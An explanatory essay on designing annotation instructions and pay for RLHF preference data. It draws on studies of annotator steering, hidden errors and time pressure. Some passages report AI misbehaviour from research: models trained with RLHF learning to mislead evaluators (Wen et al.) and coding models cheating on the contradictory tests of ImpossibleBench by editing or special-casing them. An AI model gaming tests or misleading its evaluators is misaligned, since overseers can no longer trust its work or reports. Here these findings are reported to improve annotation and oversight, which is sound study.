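The researchers ran three main studies. In one, they displayed the relevant numbers beside each drive, which nobody could do in a real project because the true reward is unknown. In another, they taught participants a rule and let them practise it with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

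One follow-up tested the teaching in a different game, and the other tested the question in a game with random jumps. The game with jumps needed another rule, expected outcome, which adds the points collected to the points that can be expected from wherever the van ends up. In the table, each percentage is the share of choices that matched the target rule. "Better" means that the reward learned from the steered choices led to near-perfect driving more often than the one learned from the control group's choices.

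| Method | People (steered / control) | Target rule | Control | Steered | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | 39 / 42 | Points collected | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Show the numbers | 43 / 42 | Quality of decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Teach the rule | 10 / 10 | Points collected | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Teach the rule | 10 / 10 | Quality of decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
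| Teach it, then switch games | 10 / 10 | Points collected | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Teach it, then switch games | 10 / 10 | Quality of decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Reword the question | 9 / 9 | Points collected | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Reword the question | 9 / 9 | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Reword it, with random jumps | 10 / 10 | Expected outcome | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
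| Reword it, with random jumps | 10 / 10 | Quality of decisions | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing people the numbers and teaching them the rule both had large effects on their choices. Rewording the question had a weaker effect, and in the main study only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant one. In the game with jumps, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") shifted choices significantly towards the decision rule instead. The researchers had voted on several candidate wordings for the main study, but they could not reliably predict a question's effect.

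The evidence on learned rewards is weaker than the column of "better" results suggests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared curves without significance tests, and some learned rewards improved even though people's choices had hardly changed. They conclude that all the training-based methods improved the learned reward, but in their own results one made it worse. They attribute this to a shortage of drives that ended early at the destination, which the points rule needs to determine the reward. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind helped. They also excluded many participants who failed attention or comprehension checks, including 33 of 60 in the main rewording study.

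One objection is that steering people's choices ends up recording the requester's own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express a preference, not their underlying values. This is convincing for the van game, where everyone had learned the same table of points and no question could alter it. But an annotator comparing two condolence letters has no such table, and some people have no settled preference until somebody asks, so a new question may well change what they value.

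The van studies also show that people will apply a standard they only half accept. Participants who had learned to count points collected rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, against 6.3 for those taught the decision rule, but the two groups followed their rules about equally closely.

Still, no neutral question was available. When the researchers asked people simply which path they preferred, the answers already fitted the decision rule much better than the points rule. A vague question also steers people, but in a direction nobody chose. Whether deliberate steering is legitimate depends on the annotators' role. A company that wants its own policy applied should steer openly and as effectively as it can. But if the annotators are meant to represent the public, the same training would destroy the independence that gives their judgement its authority, as Coyne points out.

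### What an undefined "better" hides

People who judge overall quality tend to give little weight to faults that take effort to find. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to rate texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria the workers considered important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models.

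The researchers then estimated how far each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Making false statements and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less. A refusal is easy to spot, but an annotator has to look up a date to find that it is wrong. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they were too rare in these texts for that to mean much.

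Asking annotators about errors directly only partly helps. In a second experiment, the researchers told the language models to write either assertively or cautiously, hid this instruction from the annotators, and checked 300 texts per kind of error themselves. Crowd workers generally missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. These comparisons use the researchers' own labels as the reference, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased.

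A first impression on one criterion can also affect how annotators judge another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response written for a different request. Annotators marked these responses as false more often, even though an irrelevant response is no more likely to be false and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

If training rewards these judgements, models may learn to sound confident. Rated quality correlated with rated assertiveness at 0.68. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, came across as more assertive than other models with the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues rightly call this evidence preliminary, because the models differed in many other ways.

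For the tenant's question about a deposit, the instruction "choose the more accurate answer" is therefore a clear improvement on "choose the better answer". But it won't be enough if annotators cannot look up the deadline, because the long, confident answer will still seem trustworthy.

### Examples that annotators copy

Requesters often explain a standard through worked examples, and annotators may copy more from these than the requester intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets that researchers use to train and test language understanding. The annotators in these projects wrote questions and other test items rather than judging a model's outputs.

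For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues looked for the most common word pattern in the examples shown to annotators. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the items annotators then wrote. In a dataset about the duration of events, every example used the words "how long", and so did 88% of the resulting questions, though there are many other ways to ask about duration. For two datasets, they also compared items written with and without examples. The pattern was much rarer without examples, which suggests that the examples caused it.

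To test how this narrowness affected models, the researchers trained them on seven of the datasets, using only items that contained the pattern, and scored how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on new items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it. Larger models fell less, from 54.5 to 50.0. When the models trained on all the items, the drops shrank to about 7% for the smaller models and 3% for the larger ones. Because the test items shared the pattern too, the overall scores made the models look more capable than they were.

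Parmar and colleagues did not study comparisons, but the same problem could arise there. If the shorter answer wins in every worked example, annotators may conclude that the requester likes short answers. Kappa would not reveal this shared mistake.

Adding more examples does not always stop annotators from repeating a pattern found in them. In five datasets, the pattern was even more common in the annotators' work than in the examples, even though these datasets had relatively many examples. The researchers recommend using varied examples, giving each annotator a different random selection, and checking for repeated patterns while the data is still coming in.

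### How OpenAI developed its instructions

These problems appeared in OpenAI's early projects. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Their instructions for Reddit posts were a few lines long. Annotators were to pick the best of four summaries. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the post. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

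The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Annotators still preferred its summaries to those written by people in 96% of the Reddit cases and 84% of the news cases.

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that they had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had never mentioned copying, which is an easy way to stay accurate. Of the 30 Reddit summaries they checked from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human summaries. This explains why the model copied, but not why annotators preferred copying to human writing. The researchers suspected that some annotators were taking a shortcut by checking for copied text, which was quick. An instruction about copying might have filled the gap, but preventing the shortcut would have required better supervision.

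Ziegler and colleagues chose the same Reddit summary as each other only about 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with annotators less often, 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix and 46% according to its main text. One reason was that annotators had to weigh accuracy against coverage and grammar without knowing which mattered more. The researchers suggested asking annotators to describe a summary's problems instead, since two people can both be right about a flaw without agreeing that it is the worst one.

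An accident in the same project showed how faithfully a reward model can learn an instruction given to annotators. For a task about writing cheerful text, the researchers had told annotators to treat sexually explicit passages as strongly negative. A programming bug then reversed the sign of the reward, and the language model soon wrote only explicit text.

The following year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, prepared their instructions much more thoroughly:

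1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, and discussed the disagreements.
2. They drafted instructions for a larger group, with a labelled example and a glossary of Reddit slang.
3. New annotators practised on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons they saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
4. During the main work, annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or on video calls.

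The new instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The researchers admitted that they had no firm rules for trading one quality off against another and told annotators they would learn this through practice and feedback. Before reading the post or comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss.

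In a separate task, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators score summaries from 1 to 7, with instructions that described what particular scores meant. A summary that contained anything absent from the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. The researchers tried the instructions on a few annotators before using them widely, and added answers to the questions this first group raised. Annotators who judged news summaries were told to care less about whether sentences flowed, because the human-written ones had started out as bullet points.

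Annotators now agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of two-way comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. When the researchers had discussed the comparisons beforehand, they agreed with one another on about 95%. Much of the earlier disagreement was evidently about what the task meant, and discussion could settle it.

The trained models also improved. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from human summaries. But the team had also changed the data, the models and the way it collected labels, so the instructions' share of the improvement is unknown.

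OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had to cover almost anything a user might ask. They told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne notes that the researchers stated plainly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and that they screened candidate annotators partly by agreement with their own rankings. Coyne objects that the instruction did not convey this. An annotator could read "harmless" as company policy, the community's standard or a matter of personal conscience.

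The three qualities also conflict, for example when a user asks for something dangerous. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data. In the final evaluations, it asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used in the final evaluations.

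Measuring how often annotators agreed would not have revealed this. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

### Rewriting "pick the better answer"

The instruction below is for a chatbot that answers tenants' questions. It assumes that the requester wants its own standard applied and has given annotators a reliable summary of the law.

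> **Comparing answers about renting a home, version 1.3.** Your choices will train a chatbot that helps tenants decide what to do, so choose the answer that would better help this tenant take the right next step. Please apply the standard below even if your own would differ, and if you think it is wrong, tell us in the comment box. Judge each answer on accuracy (the legal summary supports every statement that could affect what the tenant does), completeness (it deals with the question asked and includes any deadline or step the tenant needs) and clarity (a tenant with no legal training could follow it on one reading). Do not reward an answer for being long, short, friendly or confident. A false statement that could cost the tenant money or a legal right outweighs everything else, and if both answers contain a serious false statement, choose "neither is acceptable". A slip that would change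 nothing for the tenant, such as the wrong year for a law, matters less than a missing deadline. For example, choose a brief, correct answer over a thorough, kind one that gives the wrong deadline. If both answers are correct but one is longer because it explains how to ask for the deposit in writing, choose the longer one. If one answer promises that the tenant will win and the other says, as the legal summary does, that the outcome depends on the contract, choose the second. If you cannot decide, please do not guess. Choose "about equal" if you have checked both answers and found no difference that matters, or "unsure" if the summary does not settle the question, and in that case tell us what is missing.

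The opening lines describe the annotators' role and would need to change for a different one. A requester who wanted tenants' own opinions would ask them which answer they would rather receive, and would delete the ranking and the examples. Accuracy is first in the ranking because people who judge overall quality tend to give it too little weight. A short answer wins in one example and a long one in another, so annotators can't use length to guess what the requester wants.

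"Unsure" and "about equal" need separate buttons because they require different fixes. Many ties may mean that the chatbot's answers are too similar to be worth comparing, while many "unsure" responses suggest that the legal summary is missing something. Developers usually leave both kinds of label out of training, which is better than training on guesses.

No published experiment has compared a chatbot trained on labels collected with a full instruction like this one with a chatbot trained on labels collected with "pick the better answer". The requester should therefore test a draft on a small scale first, as Stiennon and colleagues did, by labelling perhaps 50 pairs itself and giving the same pairs to a few annotators. The pairs they label differently will make better borderline examples than invented ones.

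Every label should be recorded with the version number of the instructions used. Suppose annotators keep disagreeing about answers that are correct but advise the tenant to hire a lawyer. The requester decides that such advice counts as incomplete when a free tribunal is available, and issues version 1.4. It can then use the recorded version numbers to find the affected pairs from version 1.3 and have only those judged again. The requester should also repeat some unchanged comparisons in each batch, because a shift in the results would show that annotators' standards had drifted even though the instructions had stayed the same. Stiennon and colleagues did this by regularly comparing the same model's summaries with human-written ones.

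## Checking that what is asked can be done

The instruction for comparing answers given to tenants assumes that annotators have a reliable summary of the law. Without one, even the clearest wording would not help them judge which answer was accurate, and if they have to choose before the next pair appears, they will choose anyway.

Annotators may be unable to do what is asked because they cannot check the answer, lack the expertise the subject needs, have too little time, or have no preference to report. In each case they still submit labels, and most of these look like ordinary judgements.

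### Judging what one cannot verify

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after the model was trained with RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, saw the model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

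Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions per task. Evaluators saw each question only once, did not know which version of the model had produced the output, and earned more for correct judgements. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks that evaluators made in a trial.

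| Task and reward | All judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row of the table, evaluators misjudged the trained model's outputs more than half the time.

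They were still trying, so a requester who monitored only effort would not have noticed a problem. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. In the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The reading task was nearly impossible from the start. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most adults around 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, evaluators were wrong about 40% of the time. Training then favoured outputs that won approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled evaluators far less often.

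Checking whether evaluators agreed would not have revealed the problem either. In the programming task, evaluators' judgements correlated with each other at 0.63, but with the programs' correctness at only 0.49. Only a comparison with answers established another way, such as by experts without a time limit, would have exposed the errors the evaluators shared.

The experiment used two tasks and small models that are now old, so its error rates don't carry over to current systems. In 2024, Wen and colleagues listed several ways to help evaluators, including AI-written critiques, debates between models, automatically generated tests and splitting a task into parts, but noted that researchers had seldom tried them on errors that are hard to spot. A requester who adopts one should test it on such errors, because help that catches only obvious mistakes may just make evaluators more confident.

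### Judging outside one's expertise

Sometimes an answer can be checked, but not by the person who receives it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) gives some idea of how often data workers feel unprepared. For this report, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents included search quality raters, writers and AI trainers at 28 vendors.

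According to the report's summary, 87% of workers are regularly assigned tasks for which they lack adequate training. This seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed results, 20% said it happened several times a day, 26% several times a week, and 37% at least once a month. So a little under half faced the problem every week, which is still a lot. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey also records workers' views of their training but doesn't test the quality of their labels.

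A requester can make this problem worse, as Google did when it changed its rules for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who rated answers from its Gemini chatbot. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting of internal guidance, reports that the contractors had been told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. In December 2024 the rule became "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could skip a prompt only if a large part of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the work to someone better qualified.

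Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help Google measure how well its systems work. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) quotes a similar answer that Google gave The Guardian in September 2025. If that is right, the change could not have taught Gemini false medical facts through these ratings, but it could still have left Google with a wrong estimate of how good Gemini's medical answers were.

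Google's defence of the new rule is partly reasonable. Someone without medical training can tell whether an answer about a drug is readable, and a rating for readability is useful. But when the form asks for one overall score, a high score given for layout also counts in favour of the dose. The note about missing expertise helps only if it stays attached to the label and somebody uses it.

A better form would have separate questions about readability and accuracy, and would let the annotator leave the accuracy question blank. The requester could then send any unanswered accuracy questions to a doctor. Nobody has published error rates from before and after Google's change, so its effect is unknown.

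Breaking results down by subject is the easiest way to spot where annotators lack expertise. If they agree with experts on everyday questions but not on medical ones, and rarely choose "unsure" on either, they are probably judging the medical answers by their style.

### Working within too little time

Time limits can stop annotators from doing a task they could otherwise do. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those respondents felt that it was often too short for accurate work. One worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Another had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

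More than 60% of the workers said that they skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time allowed was too short, and a third did so every week. Others rush. The worker who checked videos said that any time beyond the estimate was unpaid, so workers who take longer to be careful earn nothing for the extra time.

Skipping is the more honest response, but it can still distort the data. If annotators skip mostly long answers, the dataset will contain mostly short ones, and a reward model will learn less about long answers, where it most needs guidance. A requester can detect this by comparing skipped items with completed ones.

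Annotators may be rushing if they spend no longer on long answers than on short ones, or if they often finish just before the time limit. Neither sign is conclusive, since some annotators read quickly and people often expand their work to fill the time. The best check is to have annotators judge a sample with no time limit and see how many labels change.

Unclear targets make it harder for workers to decide when to slow down. Only 14% of respondents said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. A manager had told one group of raters they would lose their jobs if they didn't complete tasks faster. If workers hear that and get no equally clear message about accuracy, they have good reason to put speed first, whatever the written instructions say.

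### Stating a preference one does not have

Even with enough time and knowledge, an annotator may have no opinion about which answer is better. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that requesters should check for this before deciding how to combine people's judgements. They draw on survey research, which has found since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, partly to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results considerably.

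Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish three states of mind:

- In an absent preference, the annotator has no view and answers because the task demands it.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot, from whatever seems important at that moment.
- A genuine preference is a settled view that stays much the same across occasions and wordings.

They treat misread instructions and careless clicks as a separate problem, because these are failures of the task and not of the preference.

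To tell these cases apart, a requester can show the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, or change the order of the options. An annotator with a settled view should give the same answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues applied repetition and rewording to two existing datasets. They also recommend changing the order of the options, but did not test this in these experiments.

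Ghafouri and colleagues studied repeated ratings using PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello", which they classed as an absent preference. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. They classed this as a constructed preference, since a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Overall, they classed 25 cases as absent preferences, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

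These proportions describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all annotations reflect no preference. They also depend on how the researchers interpreted each case. Few people are likely to have strong views about a greeting, but someone might still find the same one friendly one day and wooden the next.

To test the effect of rewording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent, annotators' two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The exact percentages could easily change with more pairs or a different researcher judging equivalence.

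### Whether inconsistency proves that no preference exists

It does not, at least for comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model itself assumes that people sometimes choose the answer they generally like less. Suppose an annotator would choose answer A 75% of the time. The chance that two separate judgements disagree is

2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375

This annotator has a real but weak preference and would still reverse it in 37.5% of repeats. An annotator with no preference would reverse their choice in 50%. Over 20 repeats, that is an average of 7.5 reversals against 10, and chance typically moves either number by about two, so a requester can't tell from 20 repeats which kind of annotator it has. Pooling 200 repeats from ten annotators would make the difference clearer, with about 75 reversals if the annotators have a weak preference and 100 if they have none.

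Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak preference of this kind can be useful for training, but they worry that the same pattern can come from people who have no view, or who respond to something a model should not learn, such as wording or position on the screen. Inattention could also produce it. They reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, so inattention doesn't fully explain the pattern, though it could still be the cause in a particular case.

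Consistency is no proof of a valid judgement either, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "long" will pass every repetition test.

### What filtering may discard

The obvious remedy is to remove inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. In their analysis, the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of annotators differed by 13.19 points out of 100. If the halves are of equal size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, roughly half the shift of over 13 points that they report in their abstract.

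The researchers obtained the changed labels by simulation, repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking the majority view. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. They did not compare these results with draws from a random half, so some of the changes may be due to having fewer people to draw from.

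A larger difficulty is how they measured inconsistency. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts and few equivalent ones, so Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme / average variance in random groups of that annotator's ratings

Suppose one annotator rates every request about self-harm at 80 and every request about privacy at 30. The variance within each theme is zero, so the ratio of that variance to the variance in a random group is also zero. A second annotator judges each request separately, rating mild ones at 20 and serious ones at 90 in both themes. The variance within a theme is about the same as in a random group, so the ratio is close to 1. By this measure the second annotator is much less consistent, despite applying a clear standard.

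Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people who make fine distinctions and keep those who react to the topic. It would also make the dataset stricter, because annotators with low ratios rated prompts as more harmful on average. That may be desirable if the stricter ratings are more accurate, but the ratio does not measure accuracy. And if the annotators are there to represent the public, a role Coyne calls authority, filtering would leave people with more permissive views underrepresented.

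Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well, so screening applicants on these traits would not have prevented the problem. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, and also suggest giving doubtful labels less weight. It is usually safer to check the items first. If many annotators reverse their judgement of the same pair, the requester should fix or drop that pair before dropping any annotators.

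### What people do when they miss a target

Production targets are another kind of demand that may be unachievable, such as when a team has to deliver 10,000 labels by Friday or a developer has promised that the next model will reach a certain score. The closest controlled evidence on misreporting under such targets comes from students playing a word game.

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested 154 undergraduates on a word game. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of seven letters. One group was told to do its best. Another had a target of nine words per round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a trial. Students in a third group had the same target and earned $2 each time they met it.

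Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine words in each round. They thought their reports were anonymous, but the researchers had given each student a unique set of letters in a final round, so they could match each report to the student's actual words without learning anyone's name.

| Instruction | Students who overstated at least once | Overstatements among rounds with exactly eight words |
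|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 |
| Target of nine words | 22.7% | 10 of 29 |
| Target of nine words, with $2 per success | 30.2% | 16 of 33 |

Misreporting was most common when students had only just missed the target. Adding a payment to the target seemed to increase misreporting, but the difference between the two target groups could be due to chance. Honest miscounting doesn't explain the pattern, because it would also have led students to understate their results, and in the target groups overstatement was clearly more common. The targets did not clearly improve performance. Students made an average of 5.5 words without a target, 5.8 with a target, and 6.2 with a target and a payment, but these differences could be due to chance.

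Most students reported honestly even when they could have taken money without being caught. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-minute rounds also left little time for the extra persistence that targets usually encourage. Researchers still dispute how much harm targets do. *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), a reply to two leading advocates of goal setting, compares targets to a strong medicine that can help but needs careful use.

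For a feedback project, the experiment suggests checking results most carefully when they barely meet a target. If a vendor must reach 90% on golden questions and reports 90.2% every week, the requester should recalculate the figure from the raw labels. However, the students were reporting their own output in a game, so the experiment doesn't show how often annotators or AI developers misreport, or how a target affects the quality of a judgement.

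### AI coders given contradictory tasks

AI systems also receive demands that they cannot meet honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. They made one version in which a single test expected the wrong result and another in which two tests expected different results from the same input. A model could pass only by violating the description, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

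The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated on 103 short tasks with contradictory tests. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all tests, which was impossible in these tasks. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to shape its code around the tests. Between the loosest and strictest prompts, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. Both rates stayed above 85% when the prompt dropped the demand to pass all tests but didn't say what to do about a faulty one.

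Prompt wording helped much less on 349 tasks from real software projects. On the version with contradictory tests, the strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Zhong and colleagues then let models end a task at once by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The strict prompt had already told models to stop when they found a faulty test, but until then the set-up had required them to continue for a fixed number of turns.

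These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The results also can't show how people would respond, because a model's reasons for passing a test may differ from an annotator's reasons for guessing. Still, telling annotators not to guess is of little use if they have no "unsure" button, just as an instruction to stop is of little use if the system provides no way to stop.

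### Running a pilot test

A requester can look for all four kinds of unachievable demand in a small pilot. Suppose the requester is about to use version 1.3 of the instruction for comparing answers to tenants. Ten annotators each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, half about deposits and half about evictions, without a time limit. They see 20 of the pairs again, after at least 20 other items, with the two answers in the opposite order. Two housing lawyers also judge 50 of the pairs, 25 on each subject, with as much time and reference material as they want.

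This comes to 1,200 judgements from annotators. At one to ten dollars each, they would cost $1,200 to $12,000. Even with the lawyers' fees added, the total is small compared with the $500,000 Lambert cites for a small data contract.

| What to measure | Warning sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Long answers take no longer than short ones | Annotators are skimming |
| Share of "unsure" | High on one subject | The material or the annotators' knowledge has a gap |
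| Share of "unsure" | Near zero where annotators often disagree with experts | Annotators are guessing, or don't know what they are missing |
| Repeat consistency | Close to half of the repeated choices change | The answers are too similar, or annotators have no preference |
| Expert check | Annotators agree with one another but not with the experts | They share a misreading or a shortcut |

The untimed results can also help set a time limit. A limit equal to the average time would be too short for roughly half of the work, so it should allow for slow annotators and long answers. The requester can then give annotators a few new pairs under the limit and check whether agreement with the lawyers falls.

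The requester can check whether annotators use the "unsure" button by including a few pairs that the legal summary does not settle. The correct response to these golden questions is "unsure". If annotators pick a winner anyway, they may believe that they will be penalised for uncertainty, and the instructions should say plainly that they won't be. Ghafouri and colleagues also advise against penalising annotators for "unsure" answers.

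Swapping the order of the answers when a pair is repeated tests memory, preference and position at once. If annotators often reverse their choices, the requester should check whether they chose the same position both times. An annotator who picks the first answer both times has chosen two different answers, probably out of habit rather than preference.

Suppose that annotators match the lawyers on 22 of the 25 deposit pairs but on only 14 of the 25 eviction pairs, and press "unsure" on 2% of both. Guessing between two answers would produce about 14 matches out of 25. Yet the annotators seldom reverse their choices on repeated eviction pairs, so they are not guessing at random and are more likely using a shared shortcut, such as trusting the answer that cites more laws. The requester should extend the legal summary to cover evictions or send those pairs to lawyers, rather than rewrite the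 definition of accuracy, which would not help much.

Samples this small give only rough estimates. If annotators match the lawyers on 40 of 50 pairs overall, the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. That is precise enough to catch a serious problem, but not to choose between two good versions of an instruction. The lawyers can also be wrong, and a pair on which they still disagree after discussion should not become a golden question.

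Some of these checks should continue once the main work begins, because new subjects and new annotators can bring back problems that the pilot solved. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the work adds 500 judgements at 50 cents each, or $250 on a budget of $5,000.

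## Setting pay, bonuses and quality checks

A pilot shows how well annotators can do a task. How well they keep doing it depends partly on how they are paid, because the requester can see their labels but not their effort. A choice between two answers looks the same in the dataset whether the annotator checked every legal deadline or clicked after reading two lines. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The requester has to tie pay to something it can see, such as finished tasks or a test score, which gives annotators a reason to pursue that measure even when it differs from good judgement.

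### What each way of paying encourages

AI data work commonly pays by the task or by the hour. A journalist in Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* labelled data for Invisible Technologies on commission, so more tasks meant more money. A freelancer on the Outlier platform told Nieman Lab that most of her projects, which involved rating chatbot answers, averaged $17 to $20 an hour. With hourly pay, the requester doesn't know how the worker spends the time. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature in The Verge, describes a writer who had to install monitoring software before she could start hourly work for Mercor.

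| Basis of pay | How annotators earn more | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks | Work faster | Care on a hard item costs them money |
| Hours | Log more time | Idle time pays as well as careful reading |
| Bonus for accuracy | Get the checkable items right | They spot the test items and relax on the rest |
| Bonus for agreement | Match other annotators | They guess the popular answer |
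| Dismissal for poor work | Pass the checks and keep the job | They hide doubts and avoid risky judgements |

Paying per task reliably increases output. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) cites a well-known study of a company that fitted car windows, whose workers did markedly better after it replaced hourly pay with pay per window. But a careless label, unlike a leaking windscreen, may never be noticed. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared several pay schemes on a difficult online task and found that requesters could trade quality for speed by choosing a different scheme.

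Some requesters try to get both speed and quality. Annotators for *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI systems on office work, had to pass an expert's quality check before their speed counted. Each day, the top quarter of those who passed earned 1.5 times the base salary. The check protects quality only as far as the expert can judge it, and a finished spreadsheet is easier to judge than a preference between two answers.

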